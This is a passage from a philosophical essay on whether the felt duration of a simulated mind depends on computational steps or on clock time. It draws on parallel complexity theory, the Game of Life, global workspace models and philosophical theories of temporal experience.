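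Waking without a sense of a gap shows that the interval left no trace the patient can now report, not that the patient felt nothing. Anaesthetists sometimes use a tourniquet to keep a paralysing drug out of one forearm, so that the patient can still move that hand. During the operation, some patients squeeze the hand when asked, and usually remember nothing about it afterwards. They may have been conscious for part of an interval that later seemed not to exist. A sense of a gap isn't good evidence of experience either, because people can work out from the daylight or a stiff neck that they have been asleep.

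People probably feel nothing while their brains have no detectable activity. Consciousness fades or disappears when fainting, anaesthesia or a loss of blood flow disrupts brain activity, so it would be surprising if it continued when none could be detected. Reports from patients whose brains were cooled to this point during surgery add little evidence, because the patients were anaesthetised before the cooling began. If they report no gap, we can't tell how much of that is due to the anaesthetic and how much to the lack of brain activity.

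These operations also don't test whether a held state could be conscious. When a brain falls silent, its pattern of firing dies away and mostly structure survives, such as the connections between neurons. Recovery is therefore more like restarting a computer from its disk after losing everything in its working memory. No patient wakes up and completes the word they were saying when the anaesthetic took effect, as the man in Shoemaker's world would. To imitate a paused computation, surgeons would have to hold every voltage in the brain exactly where it was mid-thought. Even then, the patient would wake with nothing to report about the gap.

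## Which unit of computation could count experienced time

If a pause adds nothing to an experience, its length must come from the steps before and after the pause. But a "step" could be an arithmetic operation, a tick of the processor's clock, a change in the model's state or a new thought, and the counts of these differ greatly. In the novel reader's simulated hour, the model changes state 3.6 million times, the hardware performs more than a billion billion operations, and the reader reads perhaps 15,000 words.

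If two runs are the same experience on the step view, they must contain the same number of units. This same-count rule can narrow the choice of unit. Seconds fail it because the hour takes 3.6 seconds on the fast machine and 115,200 on the slow one. Defenders of the clock view will therefore reject the rule, but defenders of the step view have to accept it. Several obvious units of computation also fail it.

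### Operations and clock cycles

Tomasik's example of an algorithm for happiness that takes 20 steps suggests counting operations. But the number of operations an algorithm takes depends on the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the processor. Suppose the code calculates, for every neuron at every step, the fraction of its voltage that leaks away in a millisecond. That fraction never changes, so a good compiler will have the processor calculate it once and reuse it. If this cuts each neuron's update from 50 operations to 20, every state s(k) is still the same to the last digit, but counting operations would make the hour two and a half times as long before the change as after it.

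A defender could count only the operations that the result requires. But that number depends on the best possible program, not the one that is running, and there may be no best program. In 1967, the computer scientist Manuel Blum proved that for some problems, whatever program you choose, there is another that is much faster on all but a finite number of inputs.

Clock cycles do better, because lowering a chip's clock speed doesn't change how many cycles a program takes. But they fail when an engineer spreads the program over more processors. How badly they fail depends on two quantities that Moine, Westrick and Tassarotti (2026) define for parallel programs in *A Separation Logic for Parallel Time Complexity with Work and Span Credits*. The work, W, is the total number of operations. The span, S, is the length of the longest chain in which each operation depends on the one before.

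In an example adapted from theirs, a program performs 20 operations and then splits into two branches. One branch performs 20 operations. The other performs one, then splits again into branches of 20 and 10. When all the branches have finished, the program performs a final 10. Its work is 81 operations, but its span is 51, along the path 20 + 1 + 20 + 10. Even with unlimited processors, the program takes at least as long as 51 operations performed one after another.

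If each operation takes one cycle, Brent's bound limits the number of cycles, T(p), that a program needs on p processors:

T(p) ≤ W/p + S.

*Parallel Work Inflation, Memory Effects, and their Empirical Analysis* (2017) gives the bound in this form, ignoring scheduling overhead and assuming that no processor sits idle while an operation is ready. Each cycle in which all the processors are busy completes p operations, so there can be at most W/p such cycles. In any other cycle, the processors carry out every ready operation, which shortens the longest remaining chain by one, so there can be at most S of these cycles.

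Suppose a run has a work of 10¹² operations and a span of 10⁶:

| Processors | Cycles from start to finish (millions) | Cycles added up over all processors (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | at most 1,001 | at most 1,001,000 |
| 1,000,000 | at most 2 | at most 2,000,000 |

On the step view, these are three runs of the same experience. Counted in cycles from start to finish, it is nearly a thousand times shorter on a thousand processors than on one. Adding up the cycles of all the processors mostly repairs this, but only by turning cycles back into a count of operations, with idle cycles thrown in. On a million processors, up to half the total could be idle. (Real programs also have far more work than span. One from quantum computing, described in *Pauli Decomposition by Character Theory* (2026), has about 1,567 times as much.)

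In the discussion that Tomasik opened, another participant thought that a brain with twice as many neurons, firing just as often, would generate twice as much utility. Tomasik replied that extra parallel computation counts only if it enhances the conscious feelings. The extra neurons probably don't make the experience longer, because they double the work but needn't increase the span.

### Ten times as many states

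A better compiler or more processors would not change the number of state transitions in the reader's hour. But a programmer chose to advance the model in steps of one millisecond. With steps of a tenth of a millisecond, the hour would take 36 million state transitions instead of 3.6 million.

The model would behave almost exactly as before. Suppose a neuron's voltage decays towards its resting level with a time constant of 20 milliseconds. With 1-millisecond steps, the program removes a twentieth of the remaining excess at each step, which leaves 35.8% after 20 milliseconds. With 0.1-millisecond steps, it removes a two-hundredth at each step, which leaves 36.7%. The exact answer is 36.8%. The reader would go through the same novel at the same pace and say that an hour had passed, but by a count of transitions the experience would be ten times as long.

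A defender of transitions could reply that the numbers differ slightly, so the computations are different and the rule doesn't apply. In a large network, such small differences might even grow until individual neurons fired at different times. It would still be strange if a slightly more accurate voltage made an experience ten times as long.

The Game of Life avoids this complication because its rules fix the size of a step, called a generation. In 2006, Brice Due completed a pattern called the OTCA metapixel, a square of 2,048 by 2,048 cells that behaves like one giant Life cell. It takes 35,328 generations to do what an ordinary cell does in one. If some Life pattern were conscious, a computational functionalist should expect a copy built from metapixels to have the same experience, even though the copy takes 35,328 times as many generations.

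*Simulating space and time* (2010) proposes that time for an entity inside a Life simulation is the number of events that happen to it, much as atomic clocks count atomic events. This number stays the same when the computer runs faster, but for the metapixel copy we would first have to decide whether the events are changes in the small cells or in the giant ones. In *The Mathematical Universe* (2007), the physicist Max Tegmark argues that nothing justifies equating an inhabitant's time with the computer's, even in classical physics. He finds it understandable that people equate steps of time with steps of computation, since in both the present state determines the next.

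### The longest chain of causes

The span is a better candidate than the work, because it depends on which operations need the results of which others, not on the number of processors. It also fits the partial order of causes that rescheduling leaves unchanged. But the span depends on how the program does its arithmetic. If a neuron receives 1,024 signals, adding them one at a time takes a chain of 1,023 additions. Adding them in pairs, then adding those sums in pairs, and so on, also takes 1,023 additions, but the longest chain is ten. If the signals are whole numbers, both methods give exactly the same total.

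We could avoid this by ignoring the arithmetic and counting only signals that pass from one neuron to another. Moine and colleagues allow this kind of choice. For example, someone analysing a sorting program might count only comparisons. The length of the longest chain of signals wouldn't depend on the compiler or on the size of the model's steps. But the chain might run through neurons that have nothing to do with the experience. Suppose two neurons in the reader's simulated spinal cord pass a signal back and forth every millisecond, while the fastest loop involved in reading takes five milliseconds. The spinal pair would set the count, and deleting it would make the hour five times shorter without affecting any word the reader takes in. To exclude the pair, we would need to know which parts of the brain matter to the experience, and we can't learn that from the graph of causes.

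### Where simulated time gets its scale

Most of these changes don't affect simulated time. It is the same whatever the compiler or the number of processors, and 36 million steps of 0.1 milliseconds make an hour, just as 3.6 million steps of 1 millisecond do. But it depends on d, the interval each step represents, and the computation itself doesn't determine d.

In the example of the leaking voltage, the program multiplies the excess by 0.95 at each step because one millisecond is a twentieth of the time constant. If a programmer relabels the step as two milliseconds and the time constant as 40, the program still multiplies by 0.95. If the programmer also doubles all the other time intervals in the simulated brain and room, the machine does the same calculations, but the simulated hour becomes two hours. Strictly speaking, simulated time therefore fails the same-count rule, because the same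 computation can be assigned any simulated duration.

One millisecond is the right label because the model then behaves as real neurons do when timed by an ordinary clock. A simulated hour is as much activity as a biological brain gets through in an hour of clock time. Borrowing a scale this way is legitimate. We call a symphony forty minutes long even if an orchestra plays it at half speed. The borrowed scale also gives a clear meaning to Bostrom and Yudkowsky's figure of 17 subjective minutes per second for an upload, because an upload can be compared with its original.

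A mind that isn't modeled on a brain has no original brain whose time could be counted. If its engineers put it in a simulated room, they could use the room's clock, but that would measure time in the room rather than in the mind. If they changed the design so that the mind updated ten times for each update of the room instead of once, it could do far more thinking in each hour shown on the room's clock.

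### Counting thoughts, or broadcasts

Perhaps the unit should be psychological, such as a thought, a shift of attention or the recognition of a word. Such units satisfy the same-count rule, since two runs with the same states contain the same thoughts. But too many units satisfy it, and they can give different lengths for the same hour. If the reader spends an hour on a difficult poem and takes in 5,000 words, that hour is a third as long as the hour with the novel if we count words, but it may be longer if we count thoughts.

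*The Subject in Subjective Time* favours a cognitive measure, the rate of mental processing relative to outside events. Mogensen discusses a similar theory, which the philosophers Valtteri Arstila and Ian Phillips use to explain why time seems to slow down in a car accident. On their account, the driver's thoughts speed up, and the driver notices that the outside world is slow by comparison. Mogensen objects that the theory doesn't define an amount of mental activity, and that there may be no natural units for it. This may not matter much when comparing two humans, but comparing very different minds could be like asking whether more charge has flowed through a wire than water through a pipe.

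One theory of consciousness does come with its own unit. Blum and Blum (2022), in *A Theory of Consciousness from a Theoretical Computer Science Perspective*, describe a "Conscious Turing Machine" based on global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to its many specialised parts. (Manuel Blum is the author of the 1967 proof.) The machine has over ten million processors and a clock that ticks about ten times a second, like the brain's alpha rhythm. It works as follows:

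1. At every tick, each processor enters a small packet of information, called a chunk, in a knockout competition.
2. The chunks advance by one round per tick. With ten million entries and two chunks per match, the competition takes about 23 rounds, or 2.3 seconds.
3. The winning chunk enters a short-term memory that holds nothing else, and one tick later every processor receives it.

A new competition starts at every tick, so once the first has finished, the machine broadcasts one chunk per tick. Blum and Blum don't propose the tick as a measure of felt duration, but it would work well as one. The count doesn't depend on how many operations the hardware needs for a tick or how long they take. A tick is one round of the competition, so dividing it further would mean changing the machine. If each match had ten chunks instead of two, the winner would emerge after about 0.7 seconds, but the machine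 would still broadcast once per tick. Even a constant pain has a length in ticks, because the machine can keep a thought going by broadcasting it repeatedly.

The tick is less useful for comparing different machines. A chunk holds roughly a line of English. A similar machine with page-sized chunks could take in a novel in far fewer ticks, and nothing in the theory implies that its ticks would be longer. Matching ticks to human time requires the figure of ten ticks a second, which comes from the brain, as the millisecond did in simulated time. It is also unclear whether a brain has ticks to count. Tomasik looked for something like a computer's clock signal in brains and found little that he could interpret. One study he quotes found no such signal in 274 cells deep in the cerebellums of monkeys, although researchers don't usually record the alpha rhythm there.

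### Frames of experience

Merino-Rajme (2014), in *A Quantum Theory of Felt Duration*, looks for the unit in experience itself. A "quantum" is a brief stretch of experience that feels like a tight whole, such as hearing the ding-dong of a doorbell, but not an entire concert. Each quantum lasts one subjective unit. The felt duration of a very short event is the fraction of a quantum it seems to fill, and that of a long event is the number of quanta the subject counts during it.

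Counting here means forming a rough impression of how many quanta have passed, which requires noticing them. In *Featured Philosop-her* (2015), Merino-Rajme uses this to explain why a good party can feel as if it has just started after three hours, even though nobody seems to speak unusually fast. The party takes up the attention the guest would need to notice the quanta, so the guest undercounts. During a dull film, the viewer's attention drifts from the screen to the quanta, so the viewer overcounts.

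Two runs with the same states would contain the same quanta and the same noticing, so the theory passes the same-count rule. But it gives two counts, the number of quanta that occur and the number noticed. The guest at the party may have had as many quanta as in any other three hours but noticed fewer of them. The number noticed seems to explain how long the party felt, while the number that occurred seems a better measure of how much experience there was. Mogensen suggests that the theory could drop the noticing and use only the number that occurred.

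*A physical approach to qualia and the emergence of conscious observers* (2022) expresses a similar idea in algebra, representing an experience of red followed by one of blue as a kind of multiplication. The two are adjacent if nothing is experienced in between, however much clock time has passed. Subjective time measures how many experiences occur, so it depends on whether a steady red counts as one long experience or many short ones.

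Mogensen raises this objection against frames in general. Even if human experience is divided into frames, which is disputed, nothing about consciousness seems to require it. If a mind's experience is continuous, we might say that a minute of its pain contains no definite number of experiences, uncountably many, or exactly one as long as nothing interrupts it. On the last option, eight hours of pain between two periods of unconsciousness would count for no more than one second. Mogensen is arguing about how bad the pain is, but the result is just as absurd as an account of how long it lasts. An analogue machine like BrainScaleS-2, whose voltages change continuously, might have a mind of this kind.

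Frames might matter because they are short bursts with unconscious gaps between them, so a mind with more frames is conscious for more of the time. Mogensen points out that we would then be measuring clock time. If each burst lasts x milliseconds and each gap y, filling the gaps with more frames can multiply conscious time by at most 1 + y/x, which is only 2 if bursts and gaps are equally long. If the bursts had no duration, their clock time would add up to zero, and we could only count them.

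Frames could also be used to compare species. Rethink Priorities estimated in 2020 that songbirds and honeybees have between two and ten times as many "subjective moments" per unit of clock time as humans. It warns, though, that the comparison with film is only a metaphor. A video camera has one frame rate, but the human visual system has several limits on how finely it can divide time, so we might have to choose a frame rate even for a single person.

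### The smallest pieces of time

Physics might provide a unit that doesn't depend on programmers or psychologists. Suppose that time comes in smallest possible pieces, and that an experience is a sequence of states, one per piece. Speeding up an experience would then make no more sense than speeding up the whole numbers. A mind that went through states 0, 0, 1, 1 instead of 0, 1 would be having a different, longer experience rather than the same one more slowly. Two minds with the same experience would therefore have experiences of the same duration.

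Even if time comes in discrete pieces, they don't have to correspond to frames of experience or steps of a computation, since a frame is a psychological unit and a step is a change in many voltages. If the smallest piece is the Planck time, about 5.4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds, one step of the novel reader's program takes about 2 × 10³⁷ pieces on the fast machine and 6 × 10⁴¹ on the slow one. Counting pieces of time is therefore a version of the clock view in which durations are whole numbers. If each piece contained its own frame of experience, nearly all of these frames would have to be almost empty.

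### Equal lengths without a unit

The step view may not need a unit. If every chair at a table has one guest in it, we know there are as many guests as chairs without counting either. Likewise, each state of the novel reader on the fast machine matches one state on the slow machine. Given the equal-amount premise, the two runs contain the same amount of experienced time, whatever that amount is.

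This works best for two runs of one program, because we don't have to decide whether states can be skipped. To match the model with millisecond steps to the finer model, we would have to pair its states with every tenth state of the finer one and treat the rest as unimportant detail. But if we can skip states, we could also match Mogensen's one-second pain, with its 1,000 identical steps, to every second step of the pain with 2,000. The defender's earlier reply to Mogensen depended on ruling this out. A defender can point out that ten steps of the finer model do the work of one step of the coarser model, whereas every step of both pains follows the same rule.

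Without a unit, the step view can still support some comparisons within one mind. The reader's first half-hour is shorter than the whole hour because the hour includes it. If a program goes through exactly the same episode twice, the two episodes together are twice as long as one. But we can't tell whether a dull half-hour is as long as the exciting one that follows it, since their states are different.

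Comparing different minds is even harder. Bostrom proposes that subjective time per hour is proportional to the computer's clock speed. This makes sense for one upload on two computers, but not for two unrelated programs on the same computer. Tomasik reports an estimate that a mouse's neurons fire 3.7 times as often as a human's on average, but he doubts that this is a good guide to the speed of experience. An AI that doesn't model a brain has no neurons to compare. Defenders of the step view could hold that an hour of its activity contains more or less experienced time than a human's hour, but that nobody yet knows how to measure the difference. If they said instead that there is no answer, they would accept most of the no-measure view and keep little more than the claim that two runs of one program feel equally long.

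## How models of temporal experience apply to a computer that moves in steps

When a pianist plays the notes C, D and E in quick succession, we hear each note give way to the next, rather than working out afterwards that the sound has changed. Philosophers disagree about how anyone can experience change in this way, and their answers matter for the novel reader, whose experience of a tune would have to come from a series of separate states. Suppose the simulated room contains a piano and each note lasts 150 milliseconds of simulated time, so the tune takes 450 steps.

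William James pointed out in 1890 that having one feeling after another does not automatically mean experiencing their succession. If one person hears C and another hears D a moment later, neither has heard C followed by D. James also distinguished the strict present, which has no duration, from the specious present, the short stretch of time that we seem to experience all at once. The philosopher Barry Dainton sorts the main accounts of temporal experience into three models in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Temporal Consciousness* (2010).

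On the cinematic model, hearing the tune is a series of momentary experiences, like the still frames of a film. You experience C, then D, then E, but no single experience presents the change between them. Philippe Chuard, for example, holds that we only seem to perceive change directly. Defenders of this model have to explain why it seems that way. For vision, Robin Le Poidevin suggests an explanation from the waterfall illusion. If you stare at a waterfall and then look at the bank beside it, part of the bank seems to flow upwards without getting any higher. Perhaps the visual system can produce a sense of pure motion that a momentary experience could contain. Critics doubt that every other sense has a similar mechanism.

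On the retentional model, an experience that takes almost no time can represent a longer stretch of time. If you hear the notes C, D and E in turn, then as E sounds you have one experience that presents all three in order. The name comes from "retention", Edmund Husserl's term for the way consciousness keeps hold of what has just passed.

On the extensional model, the experience takes as long as the tune and has the experiences of C, D and E as successive parts. Dainton defends this model and holds that we experience neighbouring parts together, but only over short intervals. According to Ian Phillips's *The Temporal Structure of Experience* (2014), Dainton puts the limit at about half a second. In a longer tune, you might hear the first note together with the second, and the second with the third, but not the first with the tenth.

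### Keeping C in memory until E arrives

Rick Grush defends a retentional model that draws on control theory, the engineering of systems such as autopilots. He proposes that the brain constantly estimates what has been happening over a short interval, not only what is happening now. When new information arrives, the brain can revise the whole estimate, including the part about the past.

Geoffrey Lee calls his version the atomic view. On this view, as Lee (2013) explains in *Subjective Duration*, a subject who experiences A happening before B experiences both at once, as happening at different times, rather than experiencing A and then experiencing B. In *Temporal Experience and the Temporal Structure of Experience*, he describes such experiences as "temporally unstructured atoms". These atoms are not instantaneous, because they depend on brain processes that take time. They can also overlap,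 so the atomic view doesn't imply that experience comes in separate bursts.

Lee's main reason for this view is what he calls the trace-integration argument. Applied to the tune, it goes like this:

1. At the ear, the timing of the signals follows the timing of the notes. The ear responds to C first, then to D, then to E.
2. To register the order and lengths of the notes, the brain has to compare earlier signals with later ones, so it must keep a trace of C until E arrives.
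3. The comparison produces a representation that codes the whole sequence at once.
4. The experience of the tune depends on this final representation, not on the signals that led up to it.
5. Therefore the experience does not consist of successive experiences of C, D and E.

A program that recognises tunes works much like steps 1 to 3. It stores each pitch in a list and compares the entries once it has enough. The fourth step is disputed. Dainton finds it plausible that brains code time in this way, but says it is more controversial whether this is the only kind of processing behind temporal experience.

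In *The Fragmentary Model of Temporal Experience and the Mirroring Constraint* (2019), Gerardo Viera argues that different parts of temporal experience work differently. He compares two devices that could each convey the order of two events and the delay between them. One plays two tones in the same order and with the same delay as the events. The other switches on two coloured lights, one showing which event came first and the other showing how long the delay was. Only the first uses time to represent time. Viera thinks the brain may use both methods. Over intervals of less than a second, a single sense may track time through the way neural activity unfolds, much as ripples on a lake show how long ago a pebble fell in. But when people press a button and a flash follows after a short delay, the two can seem closer together than they were, or even in the opposite order.

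An engineer designing an artificial mind could choose either method. A simulated brain would use whichever methods the original brain used, so any of the three models could still apply to the novel reader.

### The tune at three speeds

Consider three machines running the reader's program. One runs at normal speed and another at 1,000 times normal speed. The third computes each step in a microsecond but then sits idle until the next day. If we assume that the reader is conscious on all of them, the models give these predictions:

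| Model | Normal speed | 1,000 times normal speed | One step a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cinematic | A series of brief experiences over 0.45 seconds | The same series over 0.45 milliseconds | The same series over about 15 months |
| Retentional | Brief experiences, the last of which represents all three notes | The same experiences, each a thousandth as long on the clock | The same experiences, each taking days or weeks |
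| Extensional | One experience with three parts, lasting 0.45 seconds | One experience with three parts, lasting 0.45 milliseconds | One experience lasting about 15 months, or only fragments |

The cinematic model fits the step view easily. The momentary experiences were always separate, so idle time between them breaks nothing up.

The retentional model fits it for a different reason. On this model, the 450 milliseconds are part of what the experience represents, and the reader's states represent the same notes on every machine. Lee also holds that the stages of the process underlying an atom may be too short to produce any experience of their own. If an atom takes 50 steps, there may be no answer to what the reader feels on day 20 on the slowest machine. But as with chess by post, this assumes that steps, not seconds, determine what counts as too short.

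But neither model shows that the runs contain equal amounts of experience. A defender of the clock view can agree that every machine produces an experience of the same 450-millisecond tune, but add that the experience lasts longer on some machines than on others. The represented time can't settle whether the amounts are equal, because it doesn't add up to the length of the whole stream. If the reader had a new experience at every step, and each represented the previous half-second, one simulated second would contain 1,000 experiences that together represented 500 seconds, mostly by repeating the same moments. Dainton raises a related objection to C. D. Broad's 1923 theory that each momentary act of awareness takes in a short stretch of time. On that theory, someone who saw one brief flash would seem to experience it many times.

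The extensional model is harder to apply to the slowest machine. Dainton describes seeing a traffic light change from red to green. Unless the subject experiences the red and green phases together, they have two successive experiences but no experience of the change. The question for the slowest machine is whether its idle time can prevent two phases from being experienced together.

A rule that an experience can't contain any gaps would exclude every machine in the table, since the voltages in an ordinary chip also settle and wait before the next tick. Such a rule would give us reason to doubt that clocked computers can hear tunes, but it wouldn't support the idea that speed matters.

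A more lenient rule would allow gaps but limit the whole experience to half a second of clock time, following Dainton's estimate for humans. On the machine from the opening example that takes 32 milliseconds per step, half a second covers only 15 steps, a tenth of a note. The reader would never experience one note giving way to another, although it would still hum the tune. On the machine running at 1,000 times normal speed, half a second covers more than eight minutes of music. The reader could experience all of it as a single present, yet it would report nothing unusual. Half a second is an estimate for human brains running at their usual speed, so we can't tell from it whether the limit is a number of seconds or an amount of processing.

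If the limit is an amount of processing, then the parts presumably belong to one experience because each state leads to the next, and idle time between steps does not separate them. An extensionalist who accepts this can say that the reader has one experience of the tune even at one step a day. But nobody has shown that causal connections are enough to make a subject experience two things together, and a critic might say that the extensionalist is merely calling the reader's scattered states one experience.

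### A one-second tone in a millisecond

Phillips defends what he calls the naive view of temporal experience, which threatens the step view more directly. He starts by noting that an experience of a long note takes time, whereas an experience of a green field isn't green. This raises the question of how the time an experience takes relates to the time it presents. Phillips (2013), in *Perceiving the Passing of Time*, asks us to imagine hearing a singer hold a long note. If you ask yourself how long your experience of the note lasted, the natural answer is that it lasted as long as the note seemed to last. When someone knocks twice at the door, you can also easily say which of your experiences was longer. Anyone who denies that these two durations match must hold that we are mistaken about our own experience.

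Phillips therefore accepts a matching principle, that an experience lasts as long as the event it presents seems to last. If you experience something as lasting two seconds, your experience must last two seconds. The principle still applies if we perceive durations without perceiving them in seconds, because it holds for any unit.

If the piano in the simulated room sounds one note for a second, a machine running at 1,000 times normal speed processes the whole note in a millisecond. If the experience lasts as long as the processing, it lasts a millisecond, so it can't be an experience of a one-second tone. Either the reader experiences a millisecond tone and reports that it lasted a second, or it experiences no tone. In both cases, two runs with the same states would feel different, contrary to the invariance argument.

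Someone could try to preserve the match by supposing that the experience lasts longer than the processing. Phillips doesn't tie the naive view to any claim about the timing of events in the brain. But the reader's experience would then continue for 999 milliseconds after the machine had finished, even if the operator had switched it off.

A better response is to question the evidence for matching. Viera argues that we infer the timing of our experiences from the timing of the events they present. If so, we would judge that the two match whether or not they did. The reader, for example, gives the same answer at every speed ratio when asked how long its experience of the note lasted. If matching requires equal numbers of seconds, that answer is right on at most one of the machines. The reader's introspection is therefore no evidence of a match in seconds.

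Daniel Dennett and Marcel Kinsbourne reject matching for a more general reason. They distinguish the time represented from the time of representing, and hold that the two can differ over short intervals. For example, the brain could register a bang before a flash and still represent the flash as first. By their distinction, the fast machine takes a millisecond to represent a second, which is not contradictory.

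Phillips agrees with Dennett that an experience could, without contradiction, last a different length of time from the events it represents, but thinks Dennett's examples make this look more likely than it is. Novels, letters and pictures can represent any stretch of time because they don't unfold in time themselves. Films do, and a single scene usually lasts as long as the events it depicts. If experience is more like film, we should expect its duration to match the duration it represents.

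### Matching less than the full duration

A defender of the naive view could drop the requirement that the number of seconds match and require only the same order. The experience of C would then have to come before the experience of D, and it does on every machine in the table. Even the simulated brain whose halves ran at different speeds nearly meets this requirement. One half could get at most ten simulated milliseconds ahead, and people usually can't tell which of two events came first when they are that close together. Phillips allows for this, because experience has to match only the temporal features it presents. But the same brain could process a flash and a bang hours apart in clock time and experience them as simultaneous. The defender would have to make an exception for simultaneity or measure the timing of experience in steps instead of seconds.

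Matching order alone leaves the clock view standing, since it says nothing about how long anything lasts.

Phillips prefers a richer version, in which we perceive only relative durations, and uses it to explain why time seems to slow down in accidents. Suppose a climber falls for one second and experiences the fall as lasting ten. By the matching principle, her experience would have to last ten seconds and continue for nine after she hit the ground, which is hard to believe. Phillips replies that she experiences the fall as lasting as long as a great deal of thinking, remembering and imagining. She does get through that much mental activity in one second, so her experience matches the fall without outlasting it.

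This also explains why survivors often report both that the world slowed down and that their thoughts sped up. The psychiatrists Russell Noyes and Roy Kletti found that, among people who had believed they were about to die, 78 per cent reported an altered passage of time and 68 per cent reported faster thoughts. Phillips suggests that we learn roughly how much thinking, and how much change in the world, usually fits into a second. When thinking speeds up relative to the world, the world seems slow or the thoughts seem fast, depending on which one a person uses as the standard.

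In the simulated room, the reader's thoughts and surroundings speed up together, so neither report would be appropriate. Phillips discusses a similar case, Christopher Peacocke's Speeded-Up Earth, where everything happens twice as fast as on Earth. He concludes that Oscar and his counterpart Fast Oscar would be exactly alike in their awareness of duration, though Peacocke uses the example to argue for the opposite. By Phillips's reasoning, a one-second tone goes with the same amount of mental activity at any speed ratio, so the fast machine doesn't violate this kind of matching.

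A change of speed in mid-tune causes a new problem. Suppose the reader shares a processor and runs at twice normal speed while it hears D, then has the processor to itself and runs at 20 times normal speed while it hears E. D takes 75 milliseconds of clock time and E takes 7.5, although the reader hears them as equally long. The reader still does the usual amount of thinking during each note, but its experiences of the two notes don't match in clock duration, as experiences of two equal knocks should. Phillips credits Lee with pointing out that cases of gradual speeding up need more careful thought. The relational account might have to compare events only with simultaneous mental activity, not with earlier events.

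It also doesn't rule out the clock view. Phillips says that the climber's experience can last just one second, provided that second is full of mental activity. A defender of the clock view can say that Fast Oscar's experience of a tune lasts half as long as Oscar's, even though it feels exactly the same to him.

Only one of these replies conflicts with the clock view, and it adds a separate dimension of subjective time. Lee describes an extensional model in which the parts of an experience have both a physical and a subjective duration, though he denies that such subjective durations exist. On this model, the experience of the tone could last a millisecond in physical time but a second in subjective time, so its subjective duration would match the tone's. This would support the step view if the sequence of states determined subjective durations. But needing an extra dimension to preserve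 matching on a fast computer is weak evidence that experience has one, especially when the relational account can explain the same reports without it.

### Taps that change place afterwards

Dennett and Kinsbourne also rely on illusions in which a later event affects the experience of an earlier one. In the "cutaneous rabbit", a device delivers five quick taps to a person's wrist, five more about 10 centimetres up the arm, and a last five 10 centimetres beyond that. People feel the taps hopping up the arm in roughly equal steps. If the device stops after the first five, they feel all five at the wrist. Where they feel the second tap therefore seems to depend on later taps. With 60 milliseconds between taps, the sixth comes 240 milliseconds after the second.

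Grush says that the subject first feels the second tap at the wrist, then has a revised experience of the series and forgets the original. Dennett and Kinsbourne call accounts like this Orwellian, because the brain rewrites its history. Dainton suggests that experience lags behind the taps until the brain has settled on a single version. Dennett and Kinsbourne call this kind of account Stalinesque, after show trials staged from a script. They reject both kinds because both assume a definite moment at which the tap becomes conscious.

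Slowing the machine down would not let us decide between Grush's and Dainton's accounts. If we simulated the experiment at 1/32 of normal speed, the 240 milliseconds would take nearly eight seconds. An engineer could stop the machine five seconds after the second tap and look up where the program placed that tap. If it was placed at the wrist, then on Grush's account this is what the subject is feeling, while on Dainton's it is a draft that the subject hasn't experienced yet. The engineer would know everything about what the program represents and when, but not which representation is conscious.

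Phillips offers an extensional account that needs neither a lost experience nor a delay. He thinks stretches of experience lasting around half a second are more basic than their parts, so what the subject feels at a moment depends on the whole stretch around it. A tap in a series of five belongs to a different stretch from a tap in a series of fifteen, so the subject may feel the two taps in different places.

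On this account, experience depends partly on the near future, which *Experience and Time*, a paper on the metaphysics of consciousness, calls implausible. The objection is more vivid if the computer runs slowly. At one step a day, where the reader feels the second tap would depend on what happens in the simulation eight months later. A defender can reply that the later event is the same number of steps ahead as it would be at normal speed. But if eight months seems too far ahead, a quarter of a second may be unacceptable too, and we may have overlooked the problem only because the interval is so short.

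### Does human perception move in steps?

If people's experience comes in discrete frames, a computer's steps may seem less of an obstacle to experience. Michael Herzog and colleagues tested whether it does by showing people a line followed by pairs of lines that seem to stream outwards from it. If the lower half of the first line is slightly offset to one side, people see the offset throughout the stream, even though the other lines are straight. If a line 330 milliseconds later is also offset, the two offsets blend, and people can't report them separately. But a further offset at 490 milliseconds doesn't blend with the one at 330, although only 160 milliseconds separate them.

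If the brain simply blended whatever was close together, it should have blended the later pair more readily than the earlier one. Herzog and colleagues therefore propose that the brain gathers information unconsciously in separate windows of up to about 450 milliseconds and produces a conscious percept from each.

The psychologist Peter White reviewed the wider evidence for frames in 2018 and found no consistent support for any particular frame length. He argued that rhythms in brain activity don't show that conscious perception has the same rhythm, and that the timing of perception seems too flexible for regular frames. The brain would also need to store information that arrived too late for one frame until the next. White thought the idea had many problems, but he didn't think anyone had refuted it.

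Even if Herzog and colleagues are right, their windows differ greatly from a computer's steps. A brain is active throughout a window, and the novel reader's program would take 450 steps to simulate one. The experiments also concern what people perceive, not whether they are conscious the whole time, and the contents of experience could change in jumps without consciousness stopping in between. Evidence that we perceive in frames therefore wouldn't show that experience can survive even a brief period in which the brain does nothing, as the reader's experience would have to between steps.

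## Whether there is a fact about how much experience a run contains

The step view and the clock view give different lengths for the novel reader's hour, but on both views it has one. Lee argues that a long stretch of experience has no felt length of its own. If he is right, and the two sides are trying to say how long the hour was for the reader, both are mistaken, because there is no such length for steps or seconds to measure.

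### An hour of pain with the brain at double speed

Lee begins with the best reason for thinking that he is wrong. Suppose you have to choose between one hour and two hours of constant pain of the same intensity. One hour is better, mainly because it involves less pain. An obvious way to make "less pain" exact is to add up the intensity over clock time. If I(t) is the intensity at clock time t, then

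amount of pain = ∫ I(t) dt,

which for a constant pain is intensity multiplied by duration. In 1997, Daniel Kahneman and two colleagues proposed measuring "experienced utility" in much this way, using ratings that people give while an experience is still going on.

Now suppose that both sessions last an hour by the clock, at the same constant intensity, but that somebody doubles the speed of all the processing in your brain just before one of them. You know that this hour will be, in some sense, exactly like two ordinary hours of the pain. Common sense tells you to choose the other session, yet the formula gives both the same amount. To get the answer that seems right, we apparently have to add up the intensity over felt time:

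amount of pain = ∫ I(t) × q(t) dt,

where q(t) is the number of felt minutes per clock minute. It is 1 in the ordinary session and 2 in the fast one.

Unlike the novel reader's two runs, these sessions take the same clock time but involve different amounts of processing. On the step view, the fast session lasts two hours for you, and on the clock view it lasts one. Most people's choice therefore supports the step view, provided that q(t) stands for something real.

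Lee calls the property that it would have to measure "phenomenal duration". The theory he attacks, the Phenomenal Metric view, gives this property four features:

- It is part of what the experience is like for its subject.
- It belongs to extended stretches of experience, such as the whole hour of pain.
- It provides at least a rough scale, so that one stretch can be about twice as long as another.
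- It has to do with how long the experience feels.

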